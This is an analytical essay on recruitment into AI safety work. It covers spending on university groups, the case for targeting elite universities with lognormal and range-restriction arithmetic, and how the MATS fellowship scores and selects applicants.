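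There seems to be no published estimate of what it costs to produce one additional AI safety researcher by recruiting early. A very rough bound is possible for university groups. A group with one undergraduate leader on the maximum 2023 package would have cost about $195,000 a year, or about $13,000 per placement if it had matched Georgia Tech's outlier year. A typical group would have spent more per placement. These figures exclude the fellowships these people go on to, which cost far more.

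### Objections

Large awards to teenagers drew some of the sharpest criticism, including from effective altruists. Critics of Atlas asked why pupils needed $50,000 when SPARC and ESPR attracted similar people with a free camp, and why the money should go to families who could afford university. A fellow replied with an internal poll of 50 to 60 fellows. Seven had parents who paid for everything, nine already had full scholarships, and 36 said that a full scholarship would help their careers or reduce their borrowing. Someone then pointed out that pupils had an incentive to answer yes if they thought the question might lead to a scholarship.

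An Atlas co-founder also stressed that the award was for educational purposes only, but some fellows valued it because it could pay for travel, tutors or their own research as well as tuition. The programmes have since changed largely as critics wanted. Atlas no longer runs, and Non-Trivial awarded about $70,000 in total in 2026, as grants for particular projects and prizes for the best ones. Pathfinder no longer pays undergraduate organisers a salary.

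Social pressure is harder to reduce than spending. *Monetary and social incentives in longtermist careers* argues that newcomers follow the example of organisers, who have high status in the group and mostly work on the long-term future. A career in the same area also brings access to well-known thinkers, large funders and shared offices. Critics quoted by the Washington Post compared the movement to a religion, and Mukobi said he understood why some people found it cultish.

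Georgia Tech's organisers would probably describe the same thing as mentoring. They pick out promising members, meet them often, tell them they would make good organisers and send them to workshops. A good teacher does much of this too, but is not usually trying to persuade a student to pursue one particular career. A student who has made most of their friends in the group may also find it awkward to conclude that its central argument is wrong.

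That matters more when students adopt a view before they know enough to judge it. Mukobi's recruitment email mentioned neither effective altruism nor longtermism, although he had come to AI safety through that movement. Paul Edwards, who helped develop a Stanford class on human extinction, worried that students were getting their ideas from online forums where members comment on one another's essays, with little input from academic experts. Timnit Gebru, formerly of Google, argued that the movement distracts from harms AI already causes. A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy replied that those harms also deserve a strong response, and that it had backed work on the speculative risks because few others did.

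Organisers say they want sceptical recruits. Atlas looked for pupils who seek out ideas that challenge their own, and the Global Challenges Project told website visitors that they were right to be sceptical. At Stanford, Edwards expected a postdoctoral fellow to teach a regular class on alignment, so that students would not have to learn about it only from each other. Non-Trivial received no reports of harm from content, ideology or relationships in its 2026 introductory programme, even through an anonymous form. This is good evidence against serious misconduct but weak evidence about persuasion, because a pupil who has adopted a view too early will rarely regard that as harm.

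The objection that organisers have taken most seriously is the delay before recruits contribute. A 16-year-old who went to ESPR in 2026 will finish a first degree in about 2031 or 2032. If very powerful AI arrives before then, the long career ahead of them is a weak reason to recruit them. Kairos used to estimate that even its best participants took one to three years to start doing useful work, and it considered moving much of its effort elsewhere. It now estimates five to nine months and is expanding its support for university groups.

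The new estimate covers only the people Kairos finds most promising, roughly the top tenth of SPAR participants and the top 30% in Pathfinder, so it can't be used to predict how long an ordinary second-year student will take, let alone a school pupil. Kairos attributes most of the change to a greater sense of urgency, which leads some people to leave university or well-paid jobs.

The kinds of workers the field needs could also change before today's pupils are ready to join it. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* predicts that the need for junior researchers will fall as AI systems improve, and Kairos argued in April 2026 that the field had a greater shortage of people who can run programmes and organisations than of researchers. Students who lead a university group get early practice at this kind of work, but most still want to become researchers, partly because technical jobs pay better.

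## Why recruiters concentrate on elite universities

No field-building organisation has had enough staff to support a strong student group at every university, so recruiters have often started with the most famous ones. They reason roughly that a small share of researchers produces a large share of research, and that the people most likely to end up in that group cluster at selective universities. On this view, recruiters should spend their limited time where such people are easiest to find.

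### Who made the argument, and what they do now

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that supports effective altruism groups, acted on this reasoning most openly. At one point it gave extra help to groups at 19 "focus universities", which it chose mainly for their record of producing influential graduates such as Nobel laureates, politicians and major philanthropists.

CEA then announced a much bigger effort, its Campus Specialist programme, and said it wanted at least a dozen top universities to have a "campus centre" with an office and full-time staff by 2024. Each centre was meant to help at least eight people a year start careers on what CEA considered the world's most important problems, and its first example of such a career was technical AI safety. CEA valued ten such people at around $80 million, assuming each would add $2 million a year over a 40-year career and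 discounting future value at 20% a year. It conceded the true figure would be several times lower, because some of these people would have found the movement anyway.

The same announcement quoted Claire Zabel, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, who thought top universities might be the "single best overall situation for EA outreach/recruitment that exists in the world". Zabel reasoned that they have a high concentration of very gifted people who will soon be influential, at an age when they are still choosing their values and careers.

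CEA's main evidence was Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey of longtermists. By the survey's scoring, student groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40% to 55% of the impact that respondents credited to groups of any kind. But most respondents were people Open Philanthropy already knew, and the survey can't show what equally well-supported groups elsewhere would have achieved.

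A list of universities that produce politicians and philanthropists is also an odd guide to where future AI researchers study. When CEA narrowed an earlier grant programme for group organisers, a commenter suggested considering Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, Johns Hopkins and UCLA, partly because of their strength in AI. Carnegie Mellon has one of the strongest computer science departments in the world, so a list made for AI safety would presumably have started with it.

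CEA closed the Campus Specialist programme in 2022 and referred organisers who wanted funding to Open Philanthropy, though it said it still found the case for focusing on top universities very strong. It then offered lighter support to many more groups, reaching 189 organisers in 34 countries in 2024. It has since planned a trial of closer support, aiming to have at least ten outstanding groups at top universities by June 2027.

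These are effective altruism groups. AI safety groups now get support mainly from Kairos, and the AI Safety Seeding Initiative works from a list of the top 100 American universities. Rankings still guide the search, but a list of 100 concentrates on elite universities much less than a list of 19 does.

### The arithmetic

The argument is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose that output is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This shape tends to arise when many independent factors multiply together, as they might in research, where a good result needs a good idea, competent execution and clear writing. Write σ for the standard deviation of log output, and Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The top 1% of a bell curve starts 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and the share of all output that comes from the top 1% of people is

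Φ(σ − 2.33).

If σ is 1, the best 1% of people produce Φ(−1.33), or about 9%, of total output, which makes them about nine times as productive as the average person.

Recruiters can't see future output, so they use a proxy, an observable sign such as a test score or a university's name. Suppose that the proxy also follows a bell curve and has a correlation of ρ with log output. If a recruiter takes the top 1% of people on the proxy, their average output, as a multiple of the population average, is

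Φ(ρσ − 2.33) / 0.01.

The table gives the results for σ = 1, along with the share of the true top 1% that the recruiter would find. The last two columns show the results if the recruiter takes the top 10% on the proxy instead.

| Correlation of proxy with log output | Average output of proxy's top 1% | Share of true top 1% found | Average output of proxy's top 10% | Share of true top 1% found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
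| 1 (perfect) | 9.2 times average | 100% | 3.9 times average | 100% |
| 0.5 | 3.4 times average | 13% | 2.2 times average | 52% |
| 0.2 | 1.7 times average | 3% | 1.4 times average | 22% |
| 0 (useless) | average | 1% | average | 10% |

The row for 0.5 supports both sides. A recruiter with 30 places and no other information has strong reason to use a proxy that more than triples average output. But a field that recruited only this way would find just 13% of the very best people. If places or recruiters' time are scarce, the higher average output (3.4) matters more. If the field badly needs a few exceptional people and can search widely, the 13% matters more, and the last column shows how much a wider search helps.

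The multiple depends only on the product of the correlation (ρ) and the spread of log output (σ), so halving either one weakens the recruiter's case equally. If both were 0.5, the top 1% on the proxy would be only 1.9 times as productive as average.

All these numbers are illustrative. Nobody seems to have measured σ for AI safety research, or ρ for university attended. Even for intelligence tests, which psychologists have studied for a century, the correlation with job performance is disputed. *How much does performance differ between people?* (Daniel and Todd, 2021) cites two meta-analyses that corrected broadly the same data differently and arrived at 0.51 and 0.22. These estimates are almost as far apart as the two middle rows of the table. They also describe typical jobs and ordinary measures of performance, so they are only a rough guide to research.

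A university's name is a cruder signal than a test score, because it is the same for everyone who attends. Recruiters probably also learn less from it about applicants to an AI safety programme than about the general population, since most applicants will already be fairly able and interested.

### How heavy is the tail?

Max Daniel, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours wrote their review to help effective altruists decide how narrowly to aim their outreach. They found that the top 1% account for about 4% to over 80% of the total in heavy-tailed fields. The top 1% of start-ups funded by the investor Y Combinator account for over 80% of the value of all the start-ups it funded. Among scientists with long careers, the top 1% write about 4% of papers and receive about 7% of citations. For comparison, the top 1% of applicants for jobs like cooking would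 produce 3.7% of the output.

Papers are therefore hardly more concentrated than cooking, at least when measured by the top 1%'s share, and citations are slightly less concentrated than the worked example. A lognormal distribution in which the top 1% had 7% of the total would have a σ of about 0.87. Start-up value is far more concentrated, but it also depends on the start-up's market, investors and other staff, so it is a poor measure of how much individual researchers differ.

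The word "heavy-tailed" can hide these differences. In the forum discussion of Daniel and Todd's post, a commenter who works in finance simulated several lognormal distributions, all of them heavy-tailed in the mathematical sense. With σ at 1, the top 1% held 9.5% of the total, close to the exact figure above. With σ at about 0.3, they held 2.2%, less than the top 1% would hold if values followed the upper half of an ordinary bell curve. Todd had suggested that multiplying two bell-shaped traits, such as intelligence and effort, can produce a heavy tail. When the commenter multiplied two traits distributed like IQ scores, the top 1% held just 1.6%. So even if research depends on several factors that multiply, those factors must vary a lot to produce a large gap between the top researchers and the rest.

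*The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) provides the largest body of evidence for extreme differences in performance. It covers 198 samples and 633,263 people, of whom 490,185 were researchers in 54 academic fields. For each field, O'Boyle and Aguinis counted the articles each author had published from January 2000 to June 2009 in the five journals with the highest impact factors. They then fitted a bell curve and a power law, a distribution with a much heavier tail, to the counts. The power law fitted better in all 54 fields. In agriculture, for example, a bell curve predicts about 35 authors with ten or more articles, but there were 460.

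This shows that the bell curve is wrong for these data, but almost any lopsided distribution would fit them better. The agricultural authors had a mean of 1.9 articles and a standard deviation of 2.5, so the fitted bell curve implies that more than a fifth of them published a negative number of articles. The samples also left out everyone who had published nothing in the top five journals, which is most researchers.

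Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that the extreme skew came largely from how O'Boyle and Aguinis measured performance. They argued that a fair measure must meet seven conditions: it must reflect behaviour, combine many behaviours, include the full range of both performers and performance, cover a fixed period, compare similar jobs, and not be distorted by people's motives. Using data from workplaces, laboratories, sport and computer simulations, they showed that measures that broke these conditions tended to look skewed, while those that came closer to meeting them fitted a bell curve better. The range of performers matters because, as Marritt explains in *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think it is*, a sample taken only from the upper end of a bell curve, such as elite scientists or athletes, looks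 highly skewed even though the whole population is not.

The reply also has weaknesses. Daniel and Todd point out that Beck and colleagues mostly compared the bell curve with an exponential distribution, whose tail is lighter than a power law's, because their software often failed to fit the power law. Both teams used the same Excel add-on. Daniel and Todd doubted the statistics on both sides enough to give these papers little weight.

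Aguinis later moved to a less extreme position. *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017) compared seven kinds of distribution across 229 samples and about 625,000 people. In 75% of the samples, the best fit was a distribution whose tail eventually falls off exponentially, much faster than a pure power law. In a plain exponential distribution, the top 1% account for 5.6% of the total, which is more than in a bell curve but well below the 9% in the worked example.

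Part of the disagreement is over what "performance" means. Beck and colleagues want to measure what people do, while a funder of AI safety research cares about the results, which can be very unequal even if the people are similar. A commenter on Daniel and Todd's post compared economics textbooks with landscaping. Almost nobody buys the tenth-best textbook, so a publisher needs the best author, but a local landscaping company does not need the best landscaper. AI safety has work of both kinds. A new method for detecting deception in models can spread easily to every lab, so it matters a great deal who can invent one. Running a set of experiments carefully is closer to landscaping. The heavy tail should therefore influence the search for future research leads more than the search for research contributors, although most newcomers start as contributors.

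Daniel and Todd also ask whether, in young fields without settled questions or methods, such as parts of AI safety, people below some level of ability have no impact at all. If so, the tail would be heavier than it is in citation data. They leave the question open, and there seems to be no data on it.

The first premise is probably true in a moderate form. The best researchers produce several times as much as the average one, and perhaps much more if one counts only ideas that change what others do. Daniel and Todd still guess that heavy tails are common in complex work, but the review made them slightly less confident, and they thought the usual arguments were "often too quick".

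### Does past success show ability?

Recruiters need to know who will do well before it happens, and a heavy tail in past results does not guarantee a heavy tail in predictions. Daniel and Todd give a simple proof. Suppose that output Y is the product of something measurable, X, and something independent that nobody can measure, L, such as luck. The best prediction of a person's output is then

E[Y | X] = X · E[L].

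Expected luck, E[L], is the same for everyone, so the predictions have the same distribution shape as X. If luck is heavy-tailed and intelligence follows a bell curve, a few people will have enormous output, but predictions based on intelligence will still follow a bell curve. A recruiter could correctly observe that a handful of people had made most of the discoveries and still be unable to predict which of the brighter candidates would do so.

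The best evidence in the review on how much of scientific success is luck comes from a 2016 study by Sinatra and colleagues, who analysed 2,887 physicists with long careers. In their model, a paper's citations are the product of a factor that stays constant for each scientist and a random factor that is new for each paper. Luck matters more than the constant factor for any single paper, but it largely averages out over a career, so the constant factor becomes the main reason some scientists collect far more citations than others.

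This supports the view that there are lasting differences between scientists, but it is of limited use to recruiters. Estimates based on a scientist's first six years of papers predicted Nobel prizes better than chance, but they can only be made 16 years after the scientist starts publishing, because the method uses citations ten years after each paper's publication. Even forecasts based on 20 papers were badly wrong about the later citation scores of about 40% of the most productive scientists. An undergraduate has no papers and a new fellow might have one, so a publication record at that stage mostly reflects luck.

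The constant factor is also less concentrated than total citations, with the top 1% of scientists holding only about 3% of it. If a recruiter could identify these scientists perfectly, their papers would receive about three times the average number of citations. If the recruiter instead selected scientists using a proxy that had a correlation of 0.5 with the factor, their papers would receive about 1.8 times the average.

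Sinatra and colleagues call the constant factor "ability", but their model can't distinguish ability from any other lasting advantage. A physicist who spends 30 years at a famous department, with good students and well-connected colleagues, would get a high score partly for being there. Early success can also bring later success by attracting jobs, money and collaborators, a process sociologists call cumulative advantage or the Matthew effect. Several commenters pointed out that researchers tend to cite the same well-known paper even when the next-best one is almost as good, so a small difference in quality can become a huge difference in citations. One asked whether a funder should pay 1,000 times more for a scientist with 1,000 times more citations, when the runner-up's work may be nearly as useful.

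Joo and colleagues found exponential tails in the distribution of output in most occupations, which suggest that some people steadily produce more per year than others. This is a simpler explanation than runaway success. They infer that a person's rate of output predicts future output, while their initial output does not. If this holds for AI safety, a fellow who keeps finishing useful small projects is more promising than one with a single early success.

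### What an elite university adds

If graduates of elite universities produce better research on average, that could be because the universities select able people, teach them well, or introduce them to useful people. Recruiters deciding where to look for talent mostly rely on the universities' selection.

Universities select partly on ability, but recruiters can often measure ability more directly. Daniel and Todd describe research by Agarwal and Gaulé on contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each additional point, out of 42, was associated with about 4.5% more citations in later mathematical work, so two contestants 20 points apart would differ by a factor of about 2.4. The relationship was almost as strong among contestants who had competed in the same year and taken their doctorates at the same university, so the score helped predict citations even when the university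 was known. Gold medallists were also about 100 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with doctorates from the top ten mathematics programmes. That comparison concerns one very rare prize, and olympiad problems are closer to mathematics than to most AI safety work, but it suggests that an elite degree is a weak signal compared with a hard test of the relevant skill.

The more selective a recruiter is, the stronger the case for concentrating on elite universities. About 4 million Americans are born each year, so each year's cohort has about 40,000 people in the top 1% on any given measure. MIT has around 4,500 undergraduates, or about 1,100 per year. Even if all of them were American and in the top 1%, MIT would have less than 3% of that group. But the top 0.1% has only about 4,000 people per cohort, and MIT could in principle have over a quarter of them. The real share must be lower,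 because admissions tests are imperfect, many students come from abroad, and family money affects who applies and gets in.

Joris, who was running CEA's university groups team but writing in a personal capacity, agreed that most of the talented people the movement would want are not at these few institutions. CEA's announcement had said that hundreds of thousands of talented, ambitious and altruistic people were clustered at top universities. Both statements can be true, because the first is about the total number of such people and the second is about how easy they are to find.

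A large university can have more students who meet a given standard than a small one, even if a much lower share of its students do. If 20% of students at a university with 5,000 undergraduates meet the standard, that is 1,000 people. A public university with 40,000 undergraduates would have 1,200 even if only 3% met it. A recruiter would have to work harder to find them at the public university, but a course with a demanding application could do much of the screening. A list made up mostly of British and American universities also sets a higher bar for students from other countries. A German or French student usually has to do something unusual to attend Oxford or MIT, while an equally able British or American student can get there by a common route.

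If elite universities produce better researchers because they teach better, field-builders could spread some of the benefit by putting good courses online, as BlueDot Impact and ARENA already do. If the benefit comes from meeting the right people, recruiting at Harvard partly creates the advantage recruiters believe they found there. Adam, the Harvard student who met his future employer at a club retreat, may have been exceptionally able, but an equally able student at a university without a club would not have been at the retreat.

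CEA's account of Stanford illustrates how much a university's effective altruism group can matter. In 2015, Stanford's group had several members who became prominent in the movement. It faded in 2016 as people graduated, and for a few years it had only one active member. Stanford selected and taught students as before, but according to CEA the group drew nobody new deeply into the movement. CEA concluded that it had missed out on several people of the same calibre as the 2015 members. The account could equally suggest that a good group at a less famous university could have found some people of that calibre.

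Much of the other evidence for concentrating on elite universities is about who holds power. Daniel and Todd cite a British government study which found that more than half of cabinet ministers and more than two-thirds of senior judges had gone to Oxford or Cambridge. Someone who wants to influence AI policy therefore has a good reason to recruit there, whether or not the graduates are unusually able, but the study is little help in predicting who will work out how to interpret a neural network.

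### The case for looking elsewhere

AI safety groups that recruit at elite universities compete with trading firms, start-ups and AI companies, which also want MIT's best programmers and can offer them more money. A student they persuade there may give up an excellent alternative, and one who says no may do something valuable anyway. CEA acknowledged this in a footnote about the people it had missed at Stanford, who it thought were probably doing "exciting, impactful things". An equally able student at a less famous university may hear from fewer recruiters and so be more likely to change plans after a single good conversation.

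This argument becomes stronger as the field grows. The first well-run group at Stanford could find people whom nobody had approached, but a second organiser there will mostly talk to students who have already heard of AI safety. The first organiser at a large public university is in the position Stanford's organisers were once in. Most universities on the Seeding Initiative's list had no group when it surveyed them, so a first organiser could probably still make a large difference on many campuses.

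People with the same education may also share blind spots, which matters more in a field where researchers still disagree about what the problems are.

Concentrating on elite universities could also hurt the field's reputation. AI safety groups ask governments to restrict a powerful industry, which is harder if opponents can portray them as a club for graduates of a few rich universities. The Washington Post already singled out elite schools in the headline of its Stanford story. Some people inside the movement are uncomfortable too. A November 2023 thread on the EA Forum, titled "What's the justification for EA being so elitist?", linked to Daniel and Todd's post. It is hard to say how much this has hurt the field, since no one appears to have tested whether an organisation's university connections affect how policymakers or the public receive its work.

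Recruiters who look more widely can't rely on university admissions offices to identify talent, but they could judge people's work directly. Daniel and Todd mention a Canadian programme that rated inventions for a small fee. Many inventors went ahead despite bad ratings, so the ratings could be checked against results. Of the inventions with the highest rating, 55% succeeded commercially, compared with none of those with the lowest. A commenter who looked at the data added that the ratings identified the top 2% well but barely separated the inventions ranked just below them. Assessors who read a research proposal or a small project might identify the standouts similarly well, but assessing thousands of them takes time, and recruiters turned to elite universities because they lacked time.

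The best reply to this is that a student group needs a minimum number of people. A reading group with two members usually won't last, and an organiser who graduates needs a successor. Suppose that one student in 300 at a very selective university would join and stay, compared with one in 1,500 elsewhere. MIT would have about 15 such students, and a college with 3,000 undergraduates would have two. This is a good reason not to start a group at every small college.

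It is a much weaker reason to stop at 19 universities. On the same assumptions, a public university with 40,000 undergraduates would have about 27 such students, more than MIT. The group at Georgia Tech, which is selective but outside the world's top 15, gets more applicants for its introductory courses than it accepts. Stanford's experience shows that even a very high density of talented students does not keep a group running if nobody makes it a priority. The minimum also applies only to groups that meet in person, whereas members of a BlueDot discussion group don't need to attend the same university, or any university.

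## How fellowships and employers choose people

A programme can read applicants' research, test them and ask their former supervisors about them, so it doesn't have to guess from the name of their university. Most programmes keep the results private, but there is a detailed record for one of them.

The record is the May 2026 review of selection at MATS that also supplied the figures on applicants' degrees. It consists of 31 short statistical analyses meant to help plan the autumn round. It names no author, and MATS does not seem to have published it officially. It seems to be an internal working document, because it uses application records and mentors' evaluations that an outsider would not have. It mentions a "Sanyu", and MATS's staff page *Sanyu Rajakumar* describes a program manager who runs the application process. The technical notes refer to a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions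 for Anthropic's coding assistant, so an AI system probably did much of the work. The commentary contradicts the tables on degrees and on other points, and the tables are the safer source.

### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

Until 2026, MATS mostly let each research stream review its own applicants. For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS reviewed them centrally for the first time. That cohort had 2,203 applicants, not counting duplicates. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers at each step.

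| Stage | People | Share of previous stage | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | – | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached mentor review | 804 | 40.4% | 36.5% |
| Heard from at least one stream | 519 | 64.6% | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 36.4% | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 66.7% | 5.7% |

Applicants first described their background and motivation and chose broad research tracks. A language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard. A language model then graded the rest against a rubric, and this step removed 1,187 people, more than half of all applicants. Those who got through chose particular streams. Mentors then read their applications, invited some to interviews or work tests, and ranked the ones they wanted. The 63 people who were ranked but got no offer went on a waiting list.

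MATS's *Summer 2026* announcement barred applicants from using language models to write any part of the application unless a test allowed it. Grading by AI is unusual in the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that programme staff are mostly very sceptical of it, except for rejecting obvious mismatches.

An offer rate of 5.7% is fairly high for an AI safety fellowship. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that many accept fewer than 3% of applicants, though that figure comes from research still unpublished when the review appeared. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* puts its own programme's rate at about 3.5% and calls rates below 5% very common. These rates are per application, and many people apply to several programmes, so a person's chance of getting into at least one must be higher. Many fellowships also accept fewer people than they have room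 for, so a low rate does not always mean that places are short.

### The composite score

For its empirical track, which attracted 1,683 of the applicants, MATS combined the grades into one number between 0 and 4:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution was itself a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). The rubric for policy applicants used analytical communication in place of technical execution.

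MATS also multiplied the research grade by 1 if the applicant's past research was directly relevant to the streams they wanted, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant. The top grade of 4 was worth 2 points for directly relevant research and 1.2 for distant research. That 0.8-point penalty is large, given that the average first-time applicant and the average empirical applicant at mentor review were less than one point apart.

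MATS chose the weights by judgment. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* compares them with alternatives by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen one they did not rank. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. MATS's weights had an AUC of 0.674, and equal weights for all five component grades had 0.675. Weights fitted to the data, which put more weight on research and mathematics and none on machine-learning engineering, had 0.710, but fitted weights nearly always look better on the data used to fit them.

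The exact weights therefore hardly matter. The relevance penalty was also about right for predicting who mentors would choose. But mentors may prefer people who have done familiar research, whether or not those people make better fellows.

### Does any of this predict good work?

After each programme, mentors rate their fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tries to predict the average of these ratings from what MATS knew when people applied. Application features explained 8% of the variance in cohort 7, 34% in cohort 8 and 26% in cohort 9. Each cohort had between 55 and 67 fellows with complete data. The commentary gives this figure as "less than 25%", which is wrong for cohorts 8 and 9.

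These percentages are probably too high. The later two regressions appear to use nine features each, and nine random features would explain about 14% of the variance among 67 people. The usual correction for this reduces the three figures to roughly zero, 23% and 12%. No feature, including the applicant's highest degree, was a strong predictor in all three cohorts.

The ratings are a crude measure too. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that one general impression accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four ratings, so a mentor who likes a fellow's research tends to rate everything else highly. Mentors may also differ in how strict they are. Both problems make good selection look worse than it is, because applications can't predict which fellows will get a lenient mentor.

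Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from cohort 6 to cohort 9, although MATS changed how it selected people. The analysis suggests that the quality of applicants limits the quality of fellows more than the selection method does. But the averages could also have stayed steady while standards rose a lot, if mentors judged each fellow against others they had recently supervised.

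In MATS cohorts 7 to 9, applicants who scored higher on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, were more likely to get in (AUC 0.70 to 0.78). Among those who got in, MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found almost no relationship between test scores and mentors' ratings, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

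### Range restriction

There is a catch in judging a test by the people who passed it. If a programme admits only high scorers, their scores will all be similar, and the small differences left between them will say little about who does better. Statisticians call this range restriction. Write r for the correlation between a test and later performance among all applicants, and u for the spread of scores among those admitted divided by the spread among all applicants. If the programme selects only on the test, the correlation among those admitted is

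r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

Suppose that a test's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with performance among all applicants, which would be very good, and that scores and performance are both normally distributed. If a programme admitted the top 5.7% on that test, the standard deviation of scores among its fellows would be about 0.37 times that among all applicants (u = 0.37), and the correlation among fellows would fall to 0.21. With 60 fellows, the margin of error on a correlation is about ±0.25, so the programme could easily conclude, wrongly, that the test was useless.

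MATS did not select on the coding test alone, so people who got in with a poor score must usually have impressed MATS in some other way, for example with good research. If that research also made them better fellows, it would offset the effect of their weaker coding, and could even make the correlation between coding scores and fellows' performance negative.

The coding test still looks like a weak predictor. Its correlation averaged about −0.09 across the 198 fellows in the three cohorts. Range restriction alone could not make a true correlation of 0.5 look that low. Fellows with low scores would also need to have made up for them with considerable strengths elsewhere. The test could still be useful for rejecting people who can barely program, because hardly any of them become fellows and the data therefore can't show how they would have done. MATS has kept a coding assessment in its empirical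 track, which now takes 3 to 5 hours.

The composite score shows the same effect. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that the score's AUC for predicting mentors' rankings was 0.82 among all empirical applicants but 0.68 among those who reached mentor review. The higher figure overstates the score's accuracy, because MATS used the score to decide which applicants mentors would see, and mentors couldn't rank the rest. Range restriction lowers the other figure. If mentors had reviewed everyone, the AUC would probably have been between the two.

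Some applicants reached the mentors despite a low score, and their results give some indication of what the score misses. About 22 of the 147 empirical applicants whom mentors ranked came from the bottom three-fifths by score. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* examines several of the routes these applicants took, including one for 23 people who had trained with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who runs a separate admissions process within MATS. Five of the nine who passed the central review were on at least one stream's ranked list, as were eight of the 14 who failed it. Passing therefore made almost no difference to this group's chances of being ranked. However, many of the rankings may have come from Nanda's own process, so they can't be treated as independent judgments by mentors who had never met these applicants.

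Another 14 people advanced because they scored in the top 10% on the coding test, and mentors ranked five of them (36%). Mentors ranked 19% of everyone at mentor review, but 14 people are too few to be sure that the strong coders did better. The commentary presents the result as a clear success because mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced normally. However, those low scorers had an average composite score of only 0.06, while the strong coders averaged 2.55, slightly above the average for everyone at mentor review.

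### What helps an applicant

MATS does not require a degree and says it looks for people whom traditional pipelines might overlook. But research counts for half of the composite score, and research experience and references are easier to get at some universities than at others. A student whose department has an AI safety professor can get relevant research and a reference from the same project, while other students may first have to find a mentor elsewhere.

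MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* sorts the referees of summer 2026 applicants by where the referees worked. The last two columns of the table below come from MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, which covers the previous cohort. They show how much higher or lower mentors rated fellows with each kind of referee than fellows without one.

| Referee's workplace | Ranked, with such a referee | Ranked, without | Difference in later rating (out of 10) | Fellows with such a referee |
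|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 19.6% | 7.2% | +0.33 | 32 |
| University, AI or machine learning | 11.3% | 7.1% | −0.49 | 40 |
| Government or policy organisation | 12.2% | 8.3% | −0.15 | 5 |
| AI industry | 10.2% | 8.3% | −0.33 | 21 |
| University, other science | 9.7% | 8.3% | +0.52 | 9 |
| Other industry | 4.4% | 9.2% | −0.31 | 5 |

A referee from an AI safety organisation was the strongest signal of any type. About 11% of applicants (250) had one, but they made up 26% of those whom mentors ranked. This does not prove that the reference itself helped, since people with such a referee have usually done some AI safety work already. Fellows with such a referee also received slightly higher ratings later, but among the 59 fellows with enough data, knowing about the referee did not improve predictions based on reviewers' scores. Applicants with a referee from academic machine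 learning were more likely to be selected but later received lower ratings, although the rating differences are small and come from a single cohort.

People who reapply also seem to do better. Mentors ranked 15.2% of people who had applied before and 6.2% of first-timers, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. Among empirical applicants who reached mentor review, mentors ranked 25.9% of returners and 14.6% of first-timers, even though the two groups had almost the same average score. This seems to conflict with the commentary, which attributes most of the overall gap to the early stages and says that mentors saw little difference between the two groups. Returners may have used the time between applications to do more research, or the weaker ones may have given up. MATS encourages people to reapply, and so do nearly all of the rejection letters from about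 20 organisations that *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* examines. Many of the letters also recommend publishing work, which takes time.

MATS also asked applicants to order a list of AI risks by importance and compared their answers with its own ordering. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, by MATS, reports that mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants in the fifth that agreed most with this ordering, and 3.8% in the fifth that agreed least. The question may identify people who understand the field, but someone who has spent a year in a university reading group will also have a better idea of the expected answer. The number of kinds of AI safety activity an applicant had taken part in barely predicted whether mentors ranked them (AUC 0.53, where 0.5 is chance), so applicants can't improve their chances much by taking more courses.

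Many fellows go from one programme to the next. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found 13 people who had moved directly between SPAR and MATS, nine between AI Safety Camp and MATS, and seven between ARENA and MATS. Each programme gives them more research to show and another possible referee.

*My MATS 11.0 application experience*, by someone who got into MATS's autumn 2026 cohort, shows how these advantages can combine. The writer had no machine-learning experience on their CV, says they did not go to a top university, and scored only 435 out of 600 on the coding test. But they had three research papers, one with a well-known co-author, as well as an internship at a large technology company and a place on a master's course at Carnegie Mellon. They spent 35 to 40 hours on the application, more than half of it on essays for nine streams, eight of which rejected them. By contrast, in *2026 Winter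 AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) describes getting full marks on an earlier MATS coding test but no offer.

### What employers ask for

Nobody seems to have published a count of degree requirements in current AI safety job adverts, so it is hard to compare AI companies, nonprofits and government institutes. Government has the clearest formal requirements, and a good portfolio can't substitute for them. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, some government posts require a particular degree, such as one in law or policy, and some require citizenship or a security clearance.

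Most of what is known about hiring at companies and nonprofits concerns skills and experience. Nearly half of the AI company jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board called for information security skills, according to the same review. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that hiring managers want a strong track record, which can come from years of work or from a few impressive projects. In its advert for a recruiting lead, MATS asks for at least three years of recruiting experience, under any job title.

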